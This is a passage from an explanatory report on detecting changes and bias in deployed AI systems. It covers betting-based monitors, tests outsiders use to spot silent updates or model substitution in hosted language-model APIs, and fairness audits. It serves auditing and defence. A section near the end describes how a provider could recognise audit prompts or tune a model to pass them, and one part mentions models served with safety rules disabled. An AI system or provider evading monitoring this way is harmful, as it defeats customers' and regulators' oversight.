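A bettor can also learn from past data which change to bet on. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to text and images, where the possible changes are too varied to list in advance. At each step, the monitor picks a possible time of change and trains a classifier to separate the items before it from those after. It then bets that the next item will look like the later ones. The return is the classifier's score for the new item minus its average score on a calibration set of normal items. The monitor must place each bet before seeing the item and must never train on the calibration set. Otherwise it could appear to win by fitting chance patterns.

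The odds are only approximately fair, because a finite calibration set gives an imperfect estimate of normal behaviour. In simulations, sets of 30 items kept the average run length above its target, while sets of 10 fell short when the target was 10,000. Thirty items would be far too few for the filter, because at a 2% error rate a set that size has a 55% chance of containing no errors. If it contained none, the bettor would win on every error, lose nothing on correct decisions, and raise a false alarm in about four days at the running example's threshold.

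Zhou and colleagues tested three kinds of data:

- **Restaurant reviews**, where the share mentioning ambience rose from 52% to 88%.
- **Bird photographs**, where the share showing a yellow bill rose from 17% to 64% or, in a separate test, the share showing a white crown rose from 30% to 95%.
- **Clinical notes** drafted by an AI scribe in a rheumatology department, from the 60 days before and after a model update. The monitor read the differences between each draft and the version the clinician signed.

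One version of the monitor used GPT-4.1-mini to suggest possible changes. GPT-4.1-mini picked out key phrases, a separate program grouped them into topics, and GPT-4.1-mini then turned the topics that had shifted most into yes-or-no questions. For the reviews, it soon produced a question about whether a review mentioned ambience. This version was the fastest on the reviews, except for a monitor given the true direction of change, which was slightly faster. A fixed monitor based on a written description of the change was slow, apparently because its numerical representation captured the description poorly.

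On the scribe notes, all the learning monitors detected the update substantially faster than the fixed ones. Those using numerical representations of the whole text, alone or combined with the proposed questions, were the fastest, probably because the update had changed the notes' overall structure. The questions were more useful for explaining the change. In one run, the share of notes from which clinicians removed unnecessary content fell from 91% to 68%. That could mean better drafts or less careful editing, but the rheumatologists also said the drafts had improved, so the alarm had detected a real change that was probably for the better.

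The evidence on false alarms is weaker for the version that uses a language model. The researchers ran the other learning monitors on unchanged streams of reviews and photographs, and those monitors met their false-alarm targets. They argue that the result carries over to the language-model version because the model only chooses the features to bet on. The guarantee would fail if the provider updated the model without notice.

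### A run length or a lifetime limit

Controlling the average run length still allows occasional false alarms for as long as the monitor runs, although Saha and Ramdas (2026) note in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* that it limits the chance of an early one. An operator may instead want at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, however long the system runs.

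A single bettor who starts with one unit can provide this. If the bets are fair, the chance that their money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, a result called Ville's inequality. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses it to monitor whether predicted probabilities still match outcomes. *Who Drifted* applied a similar test to an AI judge's scores on its anchor set. The test raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged runs and detected 83% to 100% of changes, depending on the data and the change. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated at every observation, raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged runs on one dataset and 67% on the other.

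A single bettor is bad at detecting a late change, because they may have lost most of their money during years of normal operation. Saha and Ramdas instead have a new bettor start at each possible point and divide one unit of money among them, with later bettors getting less. Under their formula, a bettor who joins after two years of audits starts with about eight billionths of a unit and must multiply it 2.4 billion times to reach 20. In the running example, a rise to 2.5% after two years takes about 73 days to detect instead of 47, and the same rise after ten years takes about 79.

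*Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, limiting the chance of any false alarm within a moving window, such as the latest year. The operator sets the threshold by simulation. A one-year window suits a team that plans its investigations a year at a time and doesn't need a guarantee covering the system's whole life.

### When items resemble their neighbours

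Bets are fair only if earlier items don't help predict the next one. Suppose every message arrives with nine near-copies that the filter judges the same way. Each piece of evidence then counts ten times, which is equivalent to dividing a CUSUM chart's threshold of 13.8 by ten. A chart designed to detect a rise to 2.5% would then raise a false alarm about every 35,000 items, although the threshold was supposed to guarantee at least 1 million items between false alarms. Random auditing largely protects the filter from this problem, but a monitor that reads every item has no such protection.

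Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, found that a guaranteed limit on false alarms can fail badly. They monitored the errors of forecasting models on five real data series, including weather, traffic and electricity use, while another program continually corrected the forecasts. A 5% limit should have allowed false alarms in about seven of 135 runs, but every run raised at least one. E-detectors also raised alarms in every run, even with a threshold of 100,000. On artificial data without correlation, the original monitor raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs.

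Some of the alarms on real data may have been correct, since Han and Qu left the series uncorrupted but didn't claim they were stable. But the monitor also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial series with no drift, where only the program correcting the forecasts changed. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), a follow-up study, measured correlations of 0.88 to 0.98 between neighbouring scores, where 1 would mean each score perfectly predicted the next.

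Each false alarm also triggered an automatic adjustment, and at one point in the weather series these adjustments made the forecast error about 12 times as large as it would otherwise have been. Han and Qu recommend testing the complete monitoring system on data without a change and publishing the number of alarms. An operator can run a similar test by replaying a period that reviewers have checked thoroughly. The operator should also have a person confirm an alarm before the system changes itself.

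### Changes too small to matter

More data makes real but trivial changes easier to detect. If the operator could check all 1 million daily items, chance would typically move the daily error rate by only 0.014 percentage points. A rise from 2% to 2.05% would be noticeable almost at once, although few operators would replace a filter because of it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) proposes setting a tolerance first and raising an alarm only when quality differs from its baseline by more than that amount. The method also allows for more random variation when neighbouring measurements are correlated.

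With a betting monitor, the operator can build in a tolerance by changing the odds. If the bets are fair at a 2.2% error rate, a bettor can't expect to gain until the rate rises above 2.2%. This also protects against a baseline that is slightly too low. But a tolerance slows detection considerably when data are scarce. At 500 audits a day, detecting a rise to 2.5% would take about 138 days instead of 47, because only the part of the rise above 2.2% counts as evidence. Tolerances are therefore most useful for monitors that process very large numbers of items.

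A large change may not require action either. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of police districts drawn to balance demand. The boundaries should change if demand moves to one area, but if it grows equally everywhere, the old ones are still the best, even though officers have more work. The paper's test measures how much worse the current decision is than the best available alternative. By this test, a wave of difficult spam would justify replacing the filter only if another filter would handle it better.

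### Choosing the threshold by cost

The operator can choose the threshold by comparing the cost of false alarms with the cost of detecting faults late. The yearly cost has two parts:

- the number of false alarms a year × the cost of investigating one
- the number of faults a year × the daily cost of a fault × the detection delay in days

A longer run length reduces the first part but increases the second. By Lorden's formula, their sum is lowest when

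run length in days = (cost of an investigation / daily cost of a fault) × evidence per day × average days between faults.

The evidence per day is the number of audits multiplied by the KL divergence. For a rise to 2.5%, it is 500 × 0.00059, or about 0.3.

Suppose a false alarm costs $5,000 to investigate and each wrong decision by the filter costs 10 cents. A rise to 2.5% adds 5,000 mistakes a day, which cost $500. If such a fault occurs every two years on average, the best run length is 10 × 0.3 × 730, or about 2,200 days (six years), close to the 5.5 years in the running example.

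| Average time between false alarms | Detection delay | False alarms, yearly cost | Undetected faults, yearly cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 39 days | $9,100 | $9,700 | $18,900 |
| 2,000 days (5.5 years) | 47 days | $900 | $11,700 | $12,600 |
| 20,000 days (55 years) | 55 days | $90 | $13,600 | $13,700 |

A run length ten times too short raises the total cost by about 50%, while one ten times too long raises it by only 9%. An operator who is unsure of the costs should therefore choose the longer run length. If each mistake costs $1 instead of 10 cents, the best run length falls to about seven months, but the delay shortens only from 47 days to 39. Doubling the audits would help more, saving about $5,500 a year in the original example and about ten times that if mistakes cost $1. The extra reviews would be worth their cost at up to 3 cents each in the first case and 30 cents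 in the second.

The same rule works for many charts. Suppose the fault that occurs every two years is equally likely to appear on any of 200 charts. Each chart then has a fault only once in 400 years, so its best run length is 200 times as long, or about 1,200 years. Together, the charts still average one false alarm about every six years. If each chart can use all 500 daily audits, the delay is about 65 days.

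## Can outsiders detect a silent change in a hosted model?

Outsiders can often detect that a hosted model has changed, sometimes for as little as 14 cents a year. Telling whether the change matters is harder, especially if the company running the model wants to hide it. A customer, researcher or regulator usually can't see the model's weights, system prompt or hardware, so they can only send questions and read the replies, which vary even when nothing has changed.

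A hosted model's replies to the same prompt vary partly by design. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, but its replies can still vary because the probabilities shift slightly with the hardware and with the other requests the computer is processing at the same time. An outsider therefore has to collect many replies before and after a possible change and test whether both sets could have come from the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) stated this problem in general form, and later studies use its test as a baseline.

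### What a model's name guarantees

A model can change while its name stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while moving it through ten documented releases. Many companies offer dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed, but none of the nine model providers in the study gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests was the one described in its published safety tests. Replicate, a hosting company, came closest to solving this problem by identifying each version with a code calculated from its contents, so that a changed version gets a different code.

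OpenAI's older interface returns a code for the configuration that handled each request. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names over two months. The four dated versions each returned between 37 and 163 different codes, so an alarm triggered by new codes would go off constantly. OpenAI doesn't say exactly what the code covers, so a new one doesn't show that the model's answers have changed.

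### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the reply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them in a test with four steps:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.
2. Repeat this in each of the two periods and average the results for each token.
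3. Calculate how far apart the two averages are for each token, and take the mean of these differences.
4. Shuffle all the replies into two random groups many times. If the random groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, the model has probably changed.

A prompt this short works because most changes to a model alter many of its weights at once, which affects its reply to almost any prompt. Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models. The test distinguished altered models from unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.915, where 1 would be perfect. It could reliably detect a single step of fine-tuning (extra training) on just one example. It was less reliable at detecting LoRA, a popular kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

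Sending one request an hour costs about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Asking 100 algebra questions instead costs $332 and gave an AUC of 0.878. The uncertainty ranges of the two methods' scores overlap, so the clear advantage of the single request is its lower price.

The main obstacle is access, because few hosted models return these probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, only 23% of working endpoints did, where an endpoint is one model as served by one company. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. One of those two, Nebius, added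 that it makes changes regularly.

The researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, compared with about six expected at the average rate. One of them was a dated version of GPT-4o that later returned 129 different configuration codes in Ristea and Mavroudis's study. The two studies covered different periods, but together they suggest that most changes in configuration code have little effect on the model's output.

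### Prompts on which the model is undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for services that return only text. It uses prompts called border inputs, for which the model's two most likely tokens are almost tied. If a model gives one token a probability of 60% and the next 30%, it will pick the first every time at temperature zero, even after a small change to the model. If the two are almost tied, tiny fluctuations decide which one appears, and a small change to the model can make the same token appear every time. The researchers prove that as the temperature approaches zero, a tied prompt becomes ever more sensitive to small changes, while an ordinary prompt becomes useless for detecting them.

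To find border inputs, the researchers send many short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one first token. They then send five of these prompts 50 times each to record the normal mix of replies. Each later check uses only three replies per prompt. If two tokens are equally likely, all three replies will match 25% of the time by chance, so relying on one prompt would cause many false alarms. The chance that the replies match on all five prompts is about 0.1%.

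Hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices and detected changes with an AUC of 0.9. The next-best test that uses only text reached 0.61 at the same cost. For a single step of fine-tuning, the AUC was 0.87.

The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, and eight showed a change that lasted at least four days. One change matched a public notice that Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model twice its size. The four-day minimum excludes brief glitches but also delays each alarm. The researchers could not measure the rate of false alarms, because nobody outside the companies knows when the models changed.

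### Fingerprints that accumulate evidence

A change too small to show up in one check may become clear over many. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, "fingerprint" an endpoint every few hours by sending it 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts. They convert the first token of each reply into a vector (a list of numbers) and measure how far the new vectors are from those in a baseline fingerprint. They use the results to update a running total of evidence, much as an e-detector does.

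In controlled trials, the first fingerprint taken after the change was enough to detect a switch to another model family, a new version, different serving software or a quantised model, which stores its weights less precisely to save money. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests. There were no false alarms, but there were too few trials to show that false alarms are rare.

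On live services, the results for Kimi K2 depended heavily on who hosted it. In November 2025, almost every fingerprint of the model at the provider DeepInfra set off an alarm, while none did at the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator. In December, the monitor flagged another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

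The tests described so far compare a service with its own past, so they can't show whether it was serving the right model to begin with. If the weights are public, an outsider can run a trusted copy and compare the service with that. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 ordinary user questions to the service once each and to their own copy 100 times each. They score every reply by how unexpected its tokens are given the trusted copy's predictions, then find where the service's reply to each question ranks among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly from lowest to highest. Too many ranks at one end or in the middle suggest a different model.

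Zhu and colleagues measured how often the test detected a substitute, averaged over cases where the service used the substitute for anything from none to all of its replies. The average detection rate was 86% to 90% for models with a hidden prompt that disabled their safety rules, and 39% to 64% for models quantised to 4 bits per weight. For two of the three models quantised to 8 bits, it was 5%, no better than chance.

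On live services, the test flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of runs at Nebius and 99% at Novita. It flagged Gemma 2 9B at Nebius in 31% of runs, below the paper's 50% threshold for a significant difference. But it flagged the same model on different local hardware in only 6% of runs, so the Nebius version may still have differed slightly.

An outsider without the weights can use the official service as the trusted copy. This is useful for checking resellers, which may charge for an expensive model while serving a cheaper one. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) send five simple requests, such as to pick a letter or number, 50 times each, because different models favour different answers. In tests on four current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, more than 99.5% of the decisions were correct, and each audit cost $0.003 to $0.048.

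Audits of real resellers have found mismatches. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that one reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official versions. *KBF* (2026), which compares how models answer questions at the edge of their knowledge, found that most of the mismatches it detected involved expensive proprietary models.

### Does the change matter?

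An alarm from a single token shows that something has changed, but the new model could be better, worse or equally good at the customer's task. To find out which, an outsider has to measure the behaviour they care about.

In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) detect changes with a betting test. They send the same prompts to the old and current models, and a separate program scores each reply, for example from 0 to 1 for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how the two models differ, and the test places a simulated bet that the next batch will differ in the same way. It reports a change once the betting balance has grown 20-fold, a threshold that limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, however long the test runs.

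The test also has a tolerance, which Richter and colleagues suggest basing on a change the user already accepts. In one trial, they set it to the difference in toxicity from changing only the model's sampling settings, such as temperature. The test still detected all five versions of Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. One of these, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version that someone had deliberately "uncensored". A company that checks only the skill it meant to improve could miss such a side effect.

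With its tolerance set to zero, the test detected the subtlest of the deliberately corrupted models in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 prompts. It needed only about 100 prompts to detect a large difference in translation quality. The researchers didn't try the test on live services. The test needs a reliable way to score the behaviour, which is difficult for something like deception, and it can miss a backdoor that only a rare phrase triggers.

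| Test | What the outsider needs | Requests to the service | Smallest change detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the service | 1 an hour | One step of fine-tuning | Unknown on live services |
| Border inputs | Text replies | 15 an hour | One step of fine-tuning, less reliably | Unknown on live services |
| Fingerprints | Text replies | 800 per fingerprint | Temperature lowered by 0.1 | None in a few trials |
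| Rank test | Text replies and the model's weights | 100 per test | Some 4-bit models, or fine-tuning on 500 examples | 6% to 9% on different hardware |
| Behavioural audit | Text replies and a way to score them | About 100 to 2,000 per test | A slight shift in toxicity | Below 5% |

A customer can run the cheap tests all the time and run the expensive behavioural audit only when one of them raises an alarm. If an endpoint sets off 0.86 alarms a year, as in the token-probability study, the customer would need about one audit a year. With a 5% false alarm rate, these audits would wrongly report a change in behaviour about once in 23 years. The customer has to save the old model's replies in advance, because that model may no longer be available when an alarm goes off.

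Suppose the operator in the running example rents the model behind the filter, and an update raises its error rate from 2% to 2.5%. The daily audits would take about 47 days to detect the increase, while a token test might detect the update within a day or so. The operator could then run the past 30 days of audited messages, about 15,000, through the updated model without any new reviews, because reviewers have already labelled them. The updated model would get about 375 wrong, compared with about 300 for the old version, and that difference is too large to be due to chance.

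This arrangement misses changes that don't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes long answers shorter. A behavioural audit every few months, even without an alarm, would cover some of them.

### Alarms from harmless changes

The more sensitive a test is, the more often it flags harmless changes, such as Parasail's hardware switch. In another case, the token-probability test flagged an endpoint whose probabilities had stayed the same. Only the text of the tokens had changed, probably because of a superficial software update. Zhu and colleagues found that an older test flagged one service in every run because its replies lacked a space at the start. When they restored the space, the test flagged 21% of runs.

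Small changes to the instructions can matter just as much. Miao and colleagues kept the same model but added instructions such as answering in lowercase. With these instructions, DeepSeek's model failed at least 99% of audits. A failed audit therefore doesn't prove that a reseller has swapped the model.

Random variation also causes false alarms. An hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 438 a year on a single endpoint. To avoid this, the token-probability study reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above a fixed minimum of 1.0. A difference of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

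Such a strict rule can miss faults that affect only some requests. In 2025, one of several Claude bugs affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak. A fault in 16% of requests moves the average by only 16% of its full effect, so it would have to change the probabilities in the affected replies by a factor of about 500 to reach the minimum.

### Services that recognise the test

A request for one token in reply to "x" looks nothing like ordinary use, so a provider could recognise it and send it to the old model while sending other requests to the new one. Zhu and colleagues use real users' questions partly for this reason, though they haven't tested their method against a provider that knows how it works. Customers could also draw their test questions from their own past requests.

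Providers can also hinder these tests without meaning to deceive anyone. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter. This minimum would raise the yearly cost of the token-probability test from $0.14 to about $1.70. Contracts may be a bigger obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

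Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider that knows the test questions can adjust a new model to answer them as the old one did. They suggest a stronger check called attestation, in which secure hardware signs each reply with a key tied to the exact model and software that produced it. Any change to either would show up in the signed record. But the provider has to install and run this system, so outsiders can't use it on their own.

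### A long series of small changes

The token-probability study compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the 24 just before it. A moving baseline like this can hide a slow series of small changes. Suppose a provider updates its model every week, and each update shifts the average log probabilities by 0.1 in the same direction. After 20 weeks, the total shift is 2.0, twice the minimum for an alarm. But no two neighbouring days differ by more than about 0.1, so the alarm never goes off.

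Leshin and colleagues avoid this by keeping the same baseline until an alarm, when the latest fingerprint replaces it. An outsider should therefore also keep the first fingerprint and the first set of scored replies, and compare the current model with them every few months.

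## How can hidden bias be found?

An operator can find a bias that develops after deployment by charting each group separately. In the running example, this cuts detection time from three years to between one and ten weeks. A bias present from the start is part of the baseline, so to find it the operator has to compare the system with something other than its own past. Both methods can show that a system treats two groups or viewpoints differently, but people still have to decide which treatment is right.

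### How an average hides a group

Suppose 5% of the filter's traffic comes from one group, such as people who write in a minority language, and the error rate on their mail rises from 2% to 4%. The filter now makes 1,000 extra mistakes a day on this group's messages. The overall error rate rises only from 2% to 2.1%, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.000025 per audited item. By Lorden's formula, a chart of all traffic needs about 550,000 audits to detect the change.

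An audited item from the affected group provides over 300 times as much evidence (0.0079), so a chart of that group alone needs only about 1,740 audits. A random daily sample of 500 items includes about 25 from the group. If the operator reserves half the audits for the group, that number rises to 250.

| Chart | Audits a day | Detection delay | Extra mistakes before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
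| All traffic | 500 | 3 years | 1.1 million |
| The group, random audits | 25 | 70 days | 70,000 |
| The group, half of all audits | 250 | 7 days | 7,000 |

All three charts use the threshold of 13.8. At 25 audits a day, this gives a false alarm about once every 110 years. Lowering the threshold to give one every 5.5 years, the same rate as the main chart, would shorten the 70 days to about 55.

An average can also completely hide a rise in one group's error rate. If the rate for everyone else falls from 2% to 1.9% at the same time, the overall rate can stay at about 2%. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) describes a real case in which programs that read chest X-rays had an overall AUC above 0.90 but missed disease most often in patients who belonged to more than one minority group.

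### What a group chart costs

The operator has to name the group in advance, and auditing it more means auditing other traffic less. If half of the audits are reserved for a group that makes up 5% of traffic, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 2.5% that affects only the other 95% takes about 94 days to detect instead of 49. The operator must also weight the two halves by their share of traffic when calculating the overall error rate, or the reserved group will count for ten times its share.

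If the operator charts 20 groups of 5% each without raising the total number of false alarms, the threshold rises to 16.8 and detection takes 85 days instead of 70. Detection is much slower for small groups. A combination such as older users of a minority language might make up 0.1% of traffic and so get one random audit every two days. At that rate, the same doubling of errors would take more than nine years to detect.

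An operator can chart the gap between groups' error rates instead of the rates themselves, so that a wave of difficult spam that affects everyone equally doesn't set off an alarm. But *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026), which compares an updated model with a frozen copy of the old one, warns that a gap can narrow because results get worse for the better-served group. If the filter's error rate stays at 4% for the small group and rises from 2% to 3% for everyone else, the gap halves while the filter makes 9,500 more mistakes a day. To catch this, the operator has to chart the separate rates too.

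Alarm thresholds for gaps between groups are also hard to reuse across datasets. Roy and colleagues used CUSUM charts to track these gaps in synthetic patient data for 16 diseases. Missed shifts and false alarms depended far more on the random set of simulated patients than on the disease, so a threshold tuned on one set failed on another. A hospital would need to set the threshold using its own records.

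### Bias that was there from the start

If the filter has had a 4% error rate on the group's mail since its first day, a chart of that rate stays flat. The operator can still compare groups within the audit sample, but bias is not the only possible cause of a gap. The group may receive more spam, or spam that is harder to recognise.

Matched pairs can show whether a spam filter treats groups differently. The operator takes a real message, changes only something that signals the group, such as the sender's name, and runs both versions through the filter. If the change has no bearing on whether the message is spam, both versions have the same correct answer, so any difference in the decisions must come from the filter. The operator doesn't need to know the correct answer, so reviewers don't have to judge the messages.

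Pairs also need fewer items than separate samples. Suppose the filter blocks 2% of legitimate messages under one name, and under another name blocks those same messages plus a further 2%. In 300 pairs, about six will get different decisions, all in the same direction. Chance alone would make all six go the same way only about 3% of the time. With two separate samples of 300 messages each, the expected difference is still 2 percentage points, but chance typically moves it by about 1.4 points.

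Swapping names reveals only bias triggered by names. The filter may also do badly on a dialect or on topics that one community writes about, and it is hard to change those without changing what the message says. The operator can instead run a second filter, built differently, on the same mail and send reviewers the messages on which the two disagree. This fails if both filters learned from the same biased data. The operator can also test the filter on a set of reference messages for which people from the affected groups have agreed on the correct labels. These labels don't depend on any filter, but the set takes work to assemble and goes out of date.

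The outside standard can also be biased. Roy and colleagues describe a widely used algorithm for finding patients who needed extra care, which gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients. It used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need, and less money had been spent on Black patients. The algorithm's overall performance figures did not reveal this bias. An audit that treated cost as the correct answer would have missed it too, but comparing the scores with how ill the patients were revealed it.

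### Fairness tests that run continuously

An auditor who checks for a gap every week faces the usual problem of repeated testing. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve it with a single bettor, who bets that the system treats two groups differently. In each round, the auditor looks at one decision from each group and multiplies the bettor's money by

1 + stake × (result for group A − result for group B),

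where a result could be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. The stake lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the bettor sets it from earlier rounds. If the groups have equal error rates, the bet is fair, so an alarm at 20 times the starting money again limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

If the filter makes 4% errors on the small group and 2% on everyone else, a bettor who knew the best stake would need about 860 pairs, or 34 days at 25 a day. This version leaves most of the audited items unused, because it pairs each of the group's items with only one of the 19 others available. Chugg and colleagues also allow bets on averages, and comparing each of the group's items with the average of 19 others would cut the time to about 19 days. A real bettor has to learn the stake, which takes longer.

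If the auditor tolerates a small gap, the expected time to an alarm grows roughly as 1/(gap − tolerance)². Tolerating 1 point of a 2-point gap therefore makes detection take at least four times as long.

In tests on credit, census and health insurance data, the betting method usually raised the alarm sooner than repeated conventional tests with the same false alarm rate. Repeated tests with no correction were faster in a few cases, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. Chugg and colleagues also show that their test eventually detects a gap that opens after a fair period. But their bound on the delay holds only up to a constant factor, which also multiplies the length of the fair period, so it doesn't rule out a delay that grows with that length. An e-detector, which keeps adding new bettors, is therefore safer for a system that has run well for years.

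In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) measured how many decisions an outside auditor needs to examine. They trained models to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and allowed a gap of up to 5 points between men and women. The table also includes a simulated hiring system from *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) that accepted 50% of men and 20% of women.

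| System | What the auditor compared | True gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hiring | Share accepted | 30 points | Steady alarms after about 85 time steps |
| Income model, older census data | Share predicted to earn over $50,000 | 17 points | Alarm after 191 decisions on average |
| Income model, California 2018 | Share predicted to earn over $50,000 | 9 points | 2,349 decisions on average, no verdict in 25% of runs |
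| Income model, older census data | The same share, among people who did earn over $50,000 | 7.5 points | No verdict in 80% of runs, with at most 3,362 decisions |

The gap in the third row is about half that in the second, but the audit needed 12 times as many decisions because the gap was much closer to the tolerance. The betting formula predicts a factor of about 11. The last row also shows that a narrower question requires more decisions, since only people with high incomes counted. A regulator who sets a tolerance of 5 points should expect many audits of systems with gaps of 6 or 7 points to end without a verdict.

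Runtime fairness monitors report, after every decision, a range that should contain the true gap. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) prove such ranges correct even when each decision depends on earlier ones and the monitor has only partial information. Their monitors update in well under a millisecond, but the ranges can be far too wide to use. In a simulated bank, the monitor needed about 4 billion observations to get within 0.1 of the true value on one measure, and about a trillion for the difference in approval rates. The cause was a very cautious assumption about how long the effects of past decisions last.

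The ranges are wide even for independent decisions. With Henzinger and colleagues' simpler formula, measuring the filter's gap to within 1 point would take about 74,000 pairs, or eight years at 25 a day. Errors are rare, which helps the bettor, but the formula doesn't take this into account.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that repeated checks are a problem for ranges too. Correcting for repeated checks makes the ranges wider. Even then, no monitor can guarantee that a system will stay fair, because without assumptions about how the system may change, a long fair record is as consistent with the system turning unfair tomorrow as with it staying fair.

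Waiting for outcomes can take longer than detecting bias once they arrive. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* replayed records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, through a monitor that checked whether the tool's error rates differed by more than 10 points between Black and White defendants. The monitor detected a violation within a month of the first usable outcomes, but those outcomes took two years to arrive because COMPAS predicts reoffending over a two-year period.

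Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, avoided that wait by monitoring how platforms reach decisions. EU law requires very large platforms to file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision in a public database. In the Google Play Store's decisions for December 2025, automated systems consistently handled more than 90% of cases in English and Italian. The share for German often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. The researchers found this clear difference between groups without access to Google's systems. It doesn't establish whether German speakers were better or worse off, since human review could mean more care or longer waits.

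### What changed on X in July 2024?

Researchers can also use change detection to look for a tilt towards a viewpoint. On 13 July 2024, Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, endorsed Donald Trump for president. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared engagement with Musk's posts and with posts from other prominent political accounts from 1 January to 25 October. They used CUSUM to find the date when engagement with Musk's posts departed from its earlier average, which was about the day of the endorsement (Iyer, 2024, *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*). They then compared the change for Musk with the change for the other accounts over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences.

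The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much Musk's figures rose relative to the comparison accounts.

| Measure | Musk's posts | Other accounts | Musk relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

A second analysis covered 56,184 posts from popular Republican and Democratic accounts and found a break on 14 July. After that date, the Republican accounts gained an estimated 952,300 more views than the Democratic ones, but retweets did not differ significantly. Gizmodo's *Researchers Claim to Pinpoint Exact Date* quotes the report as calling this a "possible recommendation bias". Iyer considers this evidence less compelling than the evidence for Musk's own account.

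The most obvious rival explanation is that the news changed what users read and shared. heise online's *X/Twitter apparently moved to the right on an identifiable date* notes that 13 July was also the day of the attempted assassination of Trump. Difference-in-differences removes anything that affects all accounts equally, but an attack on Trump and an endorsement by Musk would naturally draw extra attention to Musk and to Republicans. That attention could have produced the whole pattern without any change to the algorithm.

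The arithmetic also exaggerates the effect. Before the break, Musk's posts averaged about 4.43 million more views than the others, and his estimated extra boost was 6.4 million. If every account's views had risen by the same 57%, that gap would also have grown by 57%, or about 2.5 million views. So more than a third of the boost could appear without any favouritism. The same objection applies to the Republican accounts' extra 952,300 views, because those accounts also started with more views.

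Choosing the date from the data adds a further bias. A search for the sharpest break in Musk's figures tends to pick a date when chance made the change look largest, so testing the same figures at that date overstates the change. The data may also have gaps because X had restricted researchers' access.

There are also reasons for suspicion. Graham and Andrejevic recall reports that about 80 engineers worked to boost Musk's posts in 2023. Their study's abstract, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, also describes a shift in engagement for all the accounts examined. A change to the platform would explain that shift, but so would an election campaign after an assassination attempt. The study is therefore good evidence that engagement changed in mid-July but weak evidence of the cause.

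### Test accounts and matched prompts

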